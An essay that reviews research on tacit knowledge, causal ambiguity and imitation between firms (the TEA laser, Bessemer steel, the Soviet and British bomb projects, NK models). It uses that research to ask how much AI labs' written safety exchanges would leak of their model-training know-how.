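# Tacit and Ambiguous Know-How: Why It Transfers Poorly Between Firms, and What AI Labs' Written Safety Exchanges Could Leak

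## Know-how, documents and the boundary between firms

Know-how is the ability to do something well, as distinct from facts that one person can state and another can check. Firms depend on it and often want to transfer it to a new plant abroad, a licensee or a partner in a joint project. Economists and management scholars have studied such transfers for decades and found that they can be very expensive and sometimes fail. This is partly because nobody has written all of the skill down, and partly because the people who have it often cannot tell which of their habits matter.

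Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) compete on this kind of know-how. They also have reasons to tell one another about dangers and safeguards. If the skill of building a model cannot be written down, a lab could perhaps share a safety document with a rival without revealing much of that skill. But the rival may learn little from the document if safety skills cannot be written down either.

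### Information and know-how

Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, use a stockroom to distinguish information from know-how. The number of items in stock, 100, is information that anyone can check by counting, while the staff's practice of ordering more when only 25 remain is know-how, because it is a rule for acting. *Knowledge of the firm, combinative capabilities, and the replication of technology* gives examples closer to a laboratory, classing knowledge of who knows what as information and knowledge of how to organise a research team as know-how.

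The reorder rule fits in one sentence, so some know-how can be written down. The rest of the storekeeper's skill usually stays unwritten: why 25 and not 40, which supplier delivers late in winter, when to ignore the rule. Know-how is tacit to the degree that people have not put it, or could not put it, into words, formulas or drawings. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Codification means writing know-how down so that others can use it without its author. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides this work into building a model, creating a language and writing messages. For the storekeeper, that would mean working out how fast the stock runs down and how long a delivery takes, settling on terms such as "reorder point", and only then writing the instruction, which probably takes the least work of the three.

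Kogut and Zander note that when firms transfer this knowledge to another site, blueprints often supply the information, though engineers may fail to identify or express some of it. Manuals supply the procedures. When manuals are not enough, firms exchange engineers and workers, as American companies did when they moved aircraft technology to Japan.

In practice, readers need their own knowledge to understand even a finished manual. Any instructions for reading it, even if included in the manual, would also have to be understood. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, relays Paul Duguid's objection that a codebook must either explain itself or be explained by a second codebook, which would then need a third, and so on without end.

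Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, used that term for a receiving firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Some of their evidence comes from psychology, where students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Some comes from industry, where firms that do their own research make better use of outside research. Even if one engineer understands a rival's paper, it does the firm little good if colleagues lack the background to follow the engineer's explanation.

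So nobody can tell from a document alone how much a reader will learn from it. A page of test results might be useless to a newcomer but give a rival that ran nearly the same tests last month the information it still lacked.

### Transfer, leakage and imitation

A transfer is a movement of know-how that both sides intend. It is complete only when the recipient can use what it received, so sending a licensee a manual is not enough by itself. Leakage occurs when know-how reaches a rival without its holder intending it to.

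Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997) define imitation as replication by a competitor, where replication means taking a competence from one concrete setting and making it work in another. They use "emulation" for a rival reaching the same result by other means. A leak need not lead to imitation, since a competitor may obtain a recipe and fail to make it work.

When two firms form a strategic alliance, know-how can be transferred and leaked in the same meeting. Sytch and Bubenzer (2008), in *Research on Strategic Alliances in Biotechnology*, describe alliances as voluntary agreements between firms to exchange, share or jointly develop products, technologies or services. Gulati and Gargiulo (1999), in *Where Do Interorganizational Networks Come From?*, explain that the legal form can range from an equity joint venture to an arm's-length contract. They add that a partner may hold back its own contribution,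 or may exploit the close relationship to use the other firm's resources or information against it.

Researchers disagree about how much alliance partners learn from each other. In *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows between firms*, Özman and Llerena studied 128 technology alliances from 1984 to 1987. They measured learning by how often the partners' patents cited each other in the five years after the alliance ended. Learning rose with the length of the alliance up to a point and then fell. It was also higher where the partners had cited each other more beforehand, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity, though firms that kept up old citing habits would produce the same pattern. Because patents are documents, this measure will miss much of the know-how that nobody wrote down, which is one reason to ask managers directly, as Bernard Simonin did in his surveys of alliances.

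### Why the same property protects and frustrates

Teece and colleagues point out that a firm can replicate a good factory by sending information alone only if its engineers have understood and written down everything relevant. Usually they haven't, so the firm must send people or pay to have the tacit knowledge written down, which often isn't possible. A competitor trying to copy the factory from its documents would be missing the same knowledge. Tacitness therefore protects the owner from rivals but also makes it harder for the owner to expand, license or teach.

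Transferring know-how can be expensive. Kogut and Zander cite a 1977 study in which David Teece examined 27 projects and estimated that transfer made up between 2 and 59% of their total cost. The cost fell each time a firm repeated the transfer, and was lower when the recipient had more experience. Legal fees and the loss of secrets did not obviously account for the cost, which Kogut and Zander attribute to codifying and teaching complex knowledge.

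Henry Bessemer's steel process, which blows air through molten iron to burn off the carbon, is an early case. Bessemer licensed the process, so he had good reason to want the buyers to succeed, yet they could not control the carbon content and their steel came out brittle. According to Advanced Materials & Processes, a magazine of the materials society ASM International, Bessemer had by luck experimented with Swedish ore, which was low in impurities. Another steelmaker, Robert Mushet, found that the remedy was to add manganese and to burn off all the carbon before putting back the amount required. An American company that worked from a different inventor's patent had the same quality problem at its pilot plant outside Detroit. A hostile copyist using ordinary ore would have done no better than the licensees, because Bessemer's success had depended partly on a lucky choice of ore.

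The two effects need not be equally strong. Teece and colleagues expect imitation to be harder than replication. A firm replicating its own process can send its engineers and let new staff watch the original plant at work, while patents and trade secret law hinder competitors. A firm also has to reveal a product to sell it, but it can profit from a production process without showing it to outsiders.

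Kogut and Zander's own evidence, from questionnaires on 82 cases in which firms moved the manufacture of 35 Swedish innovations abroad, supports this. The harder a technology was to codify and teach, the more likely the firm was to transfer it to a wholly owned subsidiary rather than a licensee. If fear of theft had driven these choices, firms might instead have kept the easily codified technologies inside, since those are the easiest to steal. Kogut and Zander conclude that people in one firm share habits and a language, which makes the firm better at moving difficult knowledge internally than across its boundary.

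Brown and Duguid argue in *Knowledge and Organization* that knowledge moves easily among people who do the same work and poorly between people who do different work, regardless of firm boundaries. An engineer may understand a competitor's engineers better than managers at the same firm do. Management writers call knowledge "sticky" when it will not move inside a firm and "leaky" when it escapes to competitors. A common explanation is that these are two kinds of knowledge, but Brown and Duguid give examples of knowledge that was both. One is the graphical user interface, the windows and icons of a modern computer screen, which researchers developed at Xerox's PARC laboratory. The idea failed to spread within Xerox, while Apple and later Microsoft made money from it.

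I'd be wrong to treat "hard to convey" as a fixed property of the knowledge, then.

The double effect holds best for a single channel and for readers with similar preparation. If a manual fails to teach a well-prepared licensee, it will probably fail to teach an equally prepared rival. The know-how can still spread through other channels, because employees change jobs and talk to friends at other companies, and competitors can take apart the products a firm sells.

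### The argument about AI labs

Training craft is the know-how that goes into building a frontier AI model: data choices, recipes, infrastructure, debugging, and judgment about what to try next. It overlaps with "algorithmic insights", the term used in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) for techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples range from new ways of cleaning training data to tricks for running a finished model more cheaply. These insights are held in code, internal documents, conversations and researchers' heads.

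Algorithmic insights are worth a lot. According to the RAND report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But an insight's value depends on who gets it. A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief could sell it to someone who has them.

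A written safety exchange is a document about risks, tests, incidents or safeguards that one lab gives to another or publishes, as labs already do to some extent. Labs might want more of these exchanges because, as the LessWrong essay *On closed door AI safety research* argues, secrecy makes safety teams repeat each other's work and leaves rivals to build stronger models without the best safeguards. Labs also fear these exchanges because safety research can be a selling point or help a competitor build more capable models, and because cooperation between competitors may attract antitrust regulators, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports.

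The research on know-how suggests a reason to think that the competitive part of this fear is too strong. As an argument with three premises, it runs:

1. Know-how that is tacit does not travel in documents.
2. Frontier training craft is mostly tacit.
3. Safety documents contain little else of competitive value.

Therefore, written safety exchanges leak little.

All three premises are empirical and matters of degree. Studies of ordinary firms bear on whether tacit know-how stays out of documents, but only evidence about the labs can settle how much of training craft is tacit. The tacit share should be measured by value, because a document could still give away a great deal if nine-tenths of the craft were tacit but the written tenth held the decisive ideas. The premise about safety documents also covers matters outside training craft, such as a product plan or an account of what a model cannot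 yet do.

The difficulty of transferring tacit know-how could limit the benefits of a safety exchange as well as its risks. Designing a good test for dangerous behaviour takes know-how, and so does noticing that a safeguard has stopped working. If documents do not convey tacit know-how, a lab may read a rival's account of such work and still be unable to do it. How often that would happen depends on how tacit safety methods are and how much the lab already knows.

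## Tacitness: know-how that is not, or cannot be, written down

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the term "tacit knowledge". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from cycling and swimming, which people can know how to do without being able to explain how they keep their balance or stay afloat. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes the better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*.

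Polanyi argues that people can describe what they attend to but are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of what they only rely on. A carpenter driving in a nail, for example, attends to the nail and relies on the feel of the hammer. Turning attention to the hammer does little to help the carpenter describe that feel, because the stroke then goes wrong. An expert writing a manual will therefore tend to record what they attend to and may not notice what is missing.

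The claim concerns only the person who has the skill and leaves open whether somebody else could describe it. A physicist can write an equation relating a bicycle's speed and lean to the curve it must follow, but the equation won't help a child who keeps falling off. Polanyi also thought that people could pass on tacit skills. According to the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, every skill has elements that nobody can specify, so apprenticeship to a master teaches it far better than instruction does.

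Polanyi's claim is also broader than the bicycle example suggests. Nonaka and von Krogh (2009), in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, report that he extended it to mathematics. Someone who solves a differential equation has to see what it is for, choose the variables and interpret the result, and a textbook can't do all of that for them. Polanyi therefore denied that any knowledge is purely explicit. If he was right, no one can say exactly what fraction of a firm's knowledge is tacit, because people need unwritten skill to use even the written part. Nonaka and von Krogh prefer to place knowledge on a continuum from tacit to explicit, which is a looser idea than Polanyi's but easier to apply to firms.

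### Three reasons for a gap in a manual

A laboratory's written procedure may omit an important step because nobody bothered to record what anyone in the building could ask about, because the writer wanted to stay ahead of other laboratories, or because the step depends on touch or judgment that the writer could not put into words. Researchers have called the missing knowledge "tacit" in all three cases, which look the same to an outside reader.

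Gaps in written know-how differ in how long they last. Someone can fill a gap left by neglect in a few days. A deliberate omission lasts as long as the motive for it, so it might disappear when two laboratories become partners. Only know-how that cannot be written down would stay out of a document whose author was both willing and thorough. Anyone who counts on tacitness to protect a secret therefore needs to know why the know-how is unwritten.

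### Copying the TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the best-known study of the problem, contains all three. It followed a new type of laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. A gas laser needs an electric discharge spread evenly through the gas, but at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser prevented this with pulses too short for an arc to form, sent across the laser's axis. The Canadian laboratory had it working early in 1968 but kept it classified until 1970.

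The equipment for the laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or didn't. Collins, a sociologist, found the British laboratories in the summer of 1971 by asking each for the names of others, and interviewed members of all seven in depth. He then conducted interviews at five North American laboratories.

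Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The available sources included preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from another laboratory through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Collins counted twelve such links, and in four of them somebody worked at the other laboratory for an extended period. Every laboratory that taught others had a working laser of its own. In two cases, scientists described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

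Even a visit was often not enough, and scientists went back or telephoned after a first attempt failed. One British group outside the sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work and they gave up.

Some of the missing details were simple. Physics Today's *Q&A*, an interview with Collins, gives the example of a large capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold it there. People working from a circuit diagram, which does not normally show wire lengths, naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the connecting lead too long and its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) too high.

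A second example concerns the electrodes of a later version. The laboratory that supplied the design gave a set of equations for their shape and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible, but another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both worked perfectly well. Collins estimates that if the laboratories had talked to one another, they would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The written information was misleading as well as incomplete, since it led readers to seek precision they did not need.

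Other gaps were deliberate. Some scientists showed visitors only part of their equipment. A subtler method was to answer every question but volunteer nothing, so that visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about. One scientist described always telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that journal articles similarly contain enough to prove that the authors have done the work but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

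This weakens the study as evidence about writing in general. The early articles were mostly claims to have been first, so their failure to teach anyone does not show that a full and honest manual would have failed. A fairer test was under way when Collins wrote. An American university laboratory had set out to build the laser from a later article that gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. The laboratory first telephoned the article's authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have another firm machine them. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work.

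Collins also admits that the case probably illustrated the point unusually well. The field was new, so the scientists had not picked up its craft as students, and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. Pinch (2013) later questioned how well some of Collins's examples support the conclusions drawn from them. Still, the pattern has turned up elsewhere. Russian scientists measured how little energy vibrating sapphire loses, and Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to the failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

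### How much could be written at a price

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for social reasons: people keep secrets or don't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Cycling through city traffic requires it, because the rider has to understand what a driver's hesitation means in that city.

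Relational tacit knowledge includes know-how left unwritten through neglect or on purpose. Somatic and collective knowledge are hard to write down, for different reasons. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins classifies as collective the laboratory craft that sometimes spreads only through an exchange of staff. The capacitor lead seems a poor fit for that category, because "keep the lead short" is easy to write down and would have saved several people considerable trouble.

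The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray pressed this point much harder in 2000, arguing that writers on innovation use "tacit" far too freely. They think whether know-how gets written down depends mostly on what the writing costs and who would gain from it. A procedure that only three people use may not be worth documenting, but it would be if three hundred factories used it. Firms may also leave know-how unwritten for fear of helping imitators. Cowan, David and Foray accept that some knowledge cannot be put into words, but think it matters less to economics than the large amount that people could write down but don't.

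They add that a group can seem to work from tacit knowledge when its members have absorbed a text so thoroughly that they no longer open it. An observer who sees no manual in use may wrongly conclude that none exists, and so mistake codified knowledge for tacit knowledge.

The TEA laser gives this view some support. Scientists published almost nothing usable while they were competing to be first, and a far more detailed article appeared later. But a reader of that article still had to make telephone calls, so putting more effort into writing had not removed the need to talk. In practice, Duguid's endless series of codebooks ends when a reader needs no further explanation, so the cost of codification depends on how much that reader already knows.

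Sometimes a firm can get the result without acquiring the skill. Nonaka and von Krogh discuss a team at Matsushita, the Japanese electronics company, that could not build a machine to knead dough properly. One of its engineers worked alongside a hotel's master baker and described the baker's hand movement as a "twisting stretch". The team then designed a machine that imitated the movement. Nonaka sees this as converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Collins disagree, because nobody had written the baker's skill down or built it into the machine.

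Ribeiro and Collins are probably right that the baker's skill included much that the machine could not do. But this would hardly matter to a competitor. Matsushita wanted good bread, and its team achieved that with a small part of the baker's skill and some engineering of its own.

### Nuclear weapons and the loss of knowledge

A skill that exists only in people can be lost when they die. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi apply this idea to the atomic bomb in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argue that if designing and making nuclear weapons also depends on unwritten skill, and nobody practises it for perhaps two generations, a government with all the surviving diagrams would still have to reinvent much of the weapon. On their account, the usual argument that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because so much of the science is public works only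 if public knowledge is enough to build one.

Most of the necessary physics was already known when the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos began. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory had room for 18 physicists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

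Weapons designers still needed experience after decades of further research. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. By then, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the bomb's actual yield came within 25% of it. They estimated that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found it impossible because the subject was "too dynamic".

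That failed textbook counts against the economists' view, since the American government had both the money and a strong motive to write the knowledge down. But it isn't decisive, because a subject that changes faster than anyone can revise the book may be very expensive to codify rather than impossible.

The Soviet bomb project is the closest thing to a test of how much stolen documents help. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who had worked closely on the plutonium bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. The Soviet team, none of whom had worked on the American project, were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. They received the documents in 1945 and tested the bomb in 1949. They took slightly longer than the original project had, even though Stalin gave the work enormous priority. Yuli Khariton, who led the design,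 later said that the documents had not substantially reduced the number of experiments.

Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped to compile a manual of the American bomb from memory. They knew the components and the principle well but knew less about how to make the parts, and none of them could make a crucible suitable for molten plutonium. The project ran from 1947 to 1952 and ended with a different design from the one it set out to copy. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the British programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons.

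These durations are weaker evidence than they look. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, a huge industrial task, and nobody knows how long the design would have taken if they had already had the material. British ministries and agencies were also slow to release skilled staff. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a new nuclear state needs, including money, processing plants and institutions able to manage a large construction project. A shortage of any of these would delay even a programme with all the necessary skill.

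MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge other weaknesses. Some of what the physicists lacked may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering. Designers who stressed judgment had an interest in doing so, because the need for judgment is an argument against banning nuclear tests, although colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered. Skill also seems to have mattered less in the step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, which three of the four countries that followed the United States took faster than the Americans had.

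The record of first nuclear tests is even harder to reconcile with a strong version of the thesis. Every country outside the United States seems to have succeeded on its first test, though those that tried to copy earlier bombs had to work very hard. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed with its first two bombs in 1953 despite having full access to the documents from Los Alamos, but it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs.

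Livermore later tested how far a small group could get with public documents alone. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the lab recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design. They did not have to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, steps that gave the Soviet and British teams so much trouble, so the experiment offers little evidence about building a bomb. But it suggests that design was the easier part to reconstruct from print, at least for people with doctorates in physics.

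MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the loss might not be permanent, because a future government would start with several advantages. It would know that a bomb is possible. Workers at nuclear power stations would still know how to handle fissile material, and makers of anti-tank weapons would know how to shape an explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out that someone content with a crude bomb would find an easier route than any government has yet taken. The article therefore supports only the more modest claim that rebuilding after a long pause would take considerable time and effort, even with good records.

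Fuchs's documents spared the Soviet team little labour, but together with the Smyth Report, an official American history published in 1945, they gave it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. A rival may therefore gain a good deal from a leak that shows which approach works, even if it still has to do the work itself.

### What the reader already knows

How tacit know-how is depends partly on who is trying to learn it. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Experience also affected what people noticed. A member of the Canadian laboratory, looking at someone else's working laser, realised that its success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which seemed quite insignificant at the time. A newcomer would have had no reason to notice the transformer.

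The same is true of documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that recipients can "repair" incomplete instructions with their own background knowledge if they belong to the same technical culture as the author or a similar one. Khariton, for example, had studied the detonation of explosives during the war, so he was better prepared than most to understand Fuchs's description of an implosion. Simonin allows for this in his alliance surveys by asking the learning firm how unclear its partner's know-how seems.

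The British veterans of Los Alamos were about as well prepared as any readers could be, and they still had to work out for themselves how to make the parts. But experts can often do without full instructions. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the second version of the TEA laser, so by then they needed to be told very little. A rival AI lab would also be an expert reader, however much of the craft of training models turns out to be unwritten.

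A careful author can misjudge such readers. The Smyth Report described the bomb only in general terms, and its release alarmed the more cautious British government. According to a 1946 account, a high-school physics teacher in the American Midwest had used the report within a year to calculate the size of an atomic bomb.

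## Causal ambiguity: not knowing which practices produce the result

A complete description of a method does not tell a copyist which changes would ruin it, and every copyist has to change something because no two sites are identical. Suppose Henry Bessemer had written down everything he did to make steel, including his use of Swedish ore. His licensees could still have failed, because the record would not have shown that the ore mattered more than the shape of the vessel. A licensee with cheaper ore nearby would probably have used that instead.

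The licensees' problem was causal ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which actions produce a result and how they interact. It can affect the people who get the result as well as those who want to copy it. Uygur (2013), in *Determinants of Causal Ambiguity and Difficulty of Knowledge Transfer within the Firm*, points out that a firm may do a job well without fully knowing what each action contributes. Tacitness is a separate problem. A baker may be unable to describe how to knead dough but still know that the bread depends on it. A factory may have a thorough manual in which a third of the steps do nothing, without knowing which steps those are.

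### Why efficient firms can stay ahead

If competitors could freely copy the best firm's methods, its extra profits would soon disappear. Lippman and Rumelt (1982), in *Uncertain Imitability*, modelled an industry in which they can't, because nobody knows in advance how efficient a new firm will be. Klein (2012), in *Why Do Firms Differ?*, reproduces a summary of the model by Peter Zemsky. It runs as follows:

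1. A large number of firms could enter the industry, each by paying a fixed cost.
2. Each entrant draws its production costs at random. It knows the odds beforehand but cannot choose the draw, and studying a successful firm does not improve the odds.
3. Firms with bad draws leave.
4. The firms that remain earn unusually high returns on average.
5. Entry stops once a further entrant would expect to make no profit.

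An invented example shows how the last two steps fit together. Suppose entry costs £10 million, and one entrant in five happens to have costs low enough to earn £50 million while the other four leave with nothing. The average entrant earns £10 million, which just covers the cost of entry. Anyone who looks at the industry later will see only firms that earned five times their outlay, but outsiders stay away because they would have only a one-in-five chance of doing the same. Neither the high profits nor the lack of new entry requires economies of scale or the power to set prices.

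Lippman and Rumelt use a random draw to represent causal ambiguity, but they don't explain the ambiguity. They therefore work out how lasting ambiguity would affect profits, but their model can't be used to estimate how common it is. Patents or a good location could also keep profits high. The model also assumes the draws are independent, whereas real entrants visit successful firms and hire their staff. If entrants learned even a little this way, later ones would have better odds and the gaps between firms would narrow.

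The model also gives reason to doubt firms' explanations of their own success. Zemsky adds that the strategy scholar Jay Barney used the same reasoning in 1986 to argue that superior performance must come from luck. That claim is too strong for firms that learn from experience, but a firm that succeeded by luck would explain its success as readily as any other firm, and its explanation might be wrong.

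### Tacitness, complexity and specificity

In 1990, Richard Reed and Robert DeFillippi named three sources of ambiguity about what causes a firm's success: tacitness, complexity and specificity.

When know-how is tacit, people can overlook possible causes of a result. For instance, builders of the TEA laser who worked from a circuit diagram had no reason to suspect that the length of a wire mattered. An investigator can't compare two laboratories on a factor that neither has noticed.

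Complex know-how leaves more possible explanations for a result. Uygur defines complexity by the number of parts in a piece of know-how and the interactions among them. Twenty practices form 190 pairs, any of which might matter. In a large organisation, few people work with enough of the practices to see how they affect one another.

Specificity means that a firm has fitted its skills and equipment to a particular customer, partner or site. A supplier that has served one carmaker for ten years may owe its low defect rate to its own inspections or to the habits of the carmaker's engineers. It has never had one without the other, so it cannot tell from its records which is responsible. Winter (1995), in *Four Rs of Profitability*, makes a similar point about teams. What each member does depends on what colleagues do, the state of the equipment, and the information that prompts each task, and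 Winter thinks the list could go on more or less indefinitely. A firm that wants a second team therefore usually needs the first to teach it, which takes skilled people away from production.

Uygur proposes that ambiguity should be lower when the new know-how resembles what the recipient already knows, and also when only a few people hold the crucial part of it. Both ideas are plausible, but the article is conceptual and does not test them.

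### The arithmetic of a near copy

Suppose a practice consists of N choices and a copyist gets each one right with probability q. If the errors are independent, the probability of getting every choice right is q^N. At q = 0.95, that probability is about 0.36 for 20 choices and about 0.08 for 50.

These numbers matter only if a near copy performs much worse than a perfect one. If 20 choices each contribute separately and equally, one mistake loses a twentieth of the benefit. The copyist who gets each choice right 95% of the time would then get 95% of the benefit on average, and might be satisfied with that.

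Two practices can interact so that adopting either one alone hurts a firm, while adopting both helps it. Suppose a factory makes goods in large batches because its machines take hours to reset. A competitor carries less stock because it makes small batches on machines that reset in minutes. If the factory copies only the small batches, its machines will stand idle for much of the day while they are reset. If it copies only the quick-reset machines, it will have paid for speed it rarely uses. Copying both would let it carry less stock, as the competitor does.

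Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, built a model that varies the number of choices, N, and how much they interact. In such models, usually called NK models, each choice's contribution depends on that choice and K others. A copied contribution is certain to match the original only if the copyist gets all K + 1 choices right. If the copyist has an independent probability q of getting each choice right, this happens with probability q^(K+1). When q is 95%, it happens for 95% of contributions if K is 0, about 74% if K is 5, and about 36% if K is 19. The rest take new values at random, so they lose whatever made the original exceptional.

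Rivkin found that when a strategy is complex, small copying errors bring large penalties, and trial and error does not reliably correct the errors. A firm that changes one choice at a time and keeps only the changes that help soon reaches a point where any single change makes things worse, even though a much better combination exists. The factory with slow machines is at such a point. Rivkin's model leaves out scarce resources and other conventional barriers to imitation, yet a rival in the model can still fail to match the leader even when the leader's strategy is fully public.

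Complexity and causal ambiguity are somewhat different obstacles to imitation. Michael Ryall's *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage* (2009) models a challenger who learns by watching, and concludes that complexity mainly obstructs learning by experiment, while causal ambiguity obstructs learning by observation. Ryall also distinguishes a strategy's real ambiguity from the ambiguity a challenger perceives. In the model, real ambiguity is necessary but not sufficient for a lasting capability-based advantage.

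The simple formula probably exaggerates how safe a complex practice is from copying. Errors are rarely independent, since a copyist who understands one part of a process tends to understand the neighbouring parts. Copyists can also correct mistakes, as the builders of the TEA laser did with their teachers' help. The risk also grows with the number of rivals. If five rivals each had an 8% chance of copying all 50 choices correctly, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about a third.

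A later simulation study, *Revisiting the imitation assumption*, also found that average results are misleading. The simulated imitators had to learn from experience to fill the gaps in what they had copied, and some caught up while others did badly. Under some conditions, imitation widened the differences between firms. Three failed imitations would therefore give an owner only weak grounds to expect a fourth to fail.

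Copying everything may not be the best aim. Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, simulated firms that copied different numbers of practices from a high performer. They found that even a firm able to copy everything should do so only occasionally, because the result also depends on how similar the two firms are and how soon the copying firm needs to benefit. When practices interact and the firms are similar, copying the amount that works best in the long run can give the worst short-run results. Copying may also push a firm out of its old habits and start it searching again, which can help whether or not the copied practice was any good.

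Firms may also copy practices that never mattered. Csaszar and Siggelkow cite a study by Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein, who found that companies associated with popular management techniques did not perform better than others, though they were more admired and paid their chief executives more. A company could therefore copy a technique perfectly from one of these admired firms without performing any better.

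### When access to the original helps most

Rivkin returned to the problem in *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), comparing a firm that repeats its own success at a new site with a rival that tries to imitate it. The firm has better, though still imperfect, information about the original than the rival does. In the simulation, this advantage helps most when the strategy is moderately complex. It matters little when the strategy is simple enough for both to copy or too intricate for either to copy.

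The q^N formula gives the same pattern. The table assumes that the owner copies each choice correctly 98% of the time and the rival 90% of the time, and that only a perfect copy works. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Linked choices | Owner succeeds | Rival succeeds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 31 |
| 20 | 67% | 12% | 55 |
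| 50 | 36% | 0.5% | 36 |
| 200 | 2% | almost never | 2 |

The gap first grows because the rival's errors accumulate faster, then shrinks because the owner starts to fail too. Where it peaks depends on the size of the owner's advantage, as in Rivkin's simulation. If the rival got each choice right 95% of the time, the gap would be widest at about 30 choices, where it would be roughly 33 points.

At moderate complexity, an owner can often succeed at a new site while most rivals fail. But this is also where a revealing document would hurt the owner most. With 20 choices, a leak that raised a rival's accuracy from 90% to 98% would raise its chance of success from 12% to 67%. With 200 choices, the same leak would raise that chance only to 2%.

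Rivkin's simulation doesn't show where the craft of training AI models falls on this scale. "Moderate" is defined only within the simulation, and nobody can count the linked choices in a real training recipe the way the simulation requires. Partial copies may also be worth having, since an AI model slightly worse than the leader's can still sell.

### Managers who disagree about their own firm

Rivkin assumes the owner knows more about the original than the rival does, but the owner may also be unsure what matters. *Issues and Trends in Causal Ambiguity Research*, a review of about 25 years of work, treats the barrier to imitation between firms and the barrier to moving know-how within a firm as separate lines of research. The two barriers can have the same cause but have opposite effects on the firm's profits.

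Barney argued in 1991 that causal ambiguity protects a firm only if its own managers do not know which practices produce the result either, because a competitor could hire a manager who did. Reed and DeFillippi regarded such complete ignorance as an extreme case, and warned that managers who do not understand what causes what inside their firm may be unable to use its skills. King and Zeithaml (2001), in *Competencies and firm performance*, called this conflict between protecting skills and using them the causal ambiguity paradox, and tested it with 224 executives in 17 organisations.

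King and Zeithaml distinguished two kinds of causal ambiguity. Linkage ambiguity is uncertainty about which of a firm's skills give it an advantage. Characteristic ambiguity comes from the nature of the skill itself, which may be tacit, for example. A hotel manager who is certain that good service brings guests back, but can't say what the staff do to provide it, faces characteristic ambiguity without linkage ambiguity.

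Theriou, Chatzoglou and colleagues, in *Knowledge Assets and Firm Performance*, repeated King and Zeithaml's study with 105 executives from 15 Greek road haulage companies and compared their findings with the original results, which came from textile manufacturers and hospitals. Interviews with the chief executives produced a list of 23 skills that mattered in the industry. Managers then rated their own company on each skill, from three points behind its competitors to three points ahead. The researchers combined the ratings into seven groups and measured how far apart each pair of managers' ratings were. The more a company's managers differed, the higher its linkage ambiguity. Simonin's measure of ambiguity in alliances relies on one executive's answers, so it cannot detect such disagreement.

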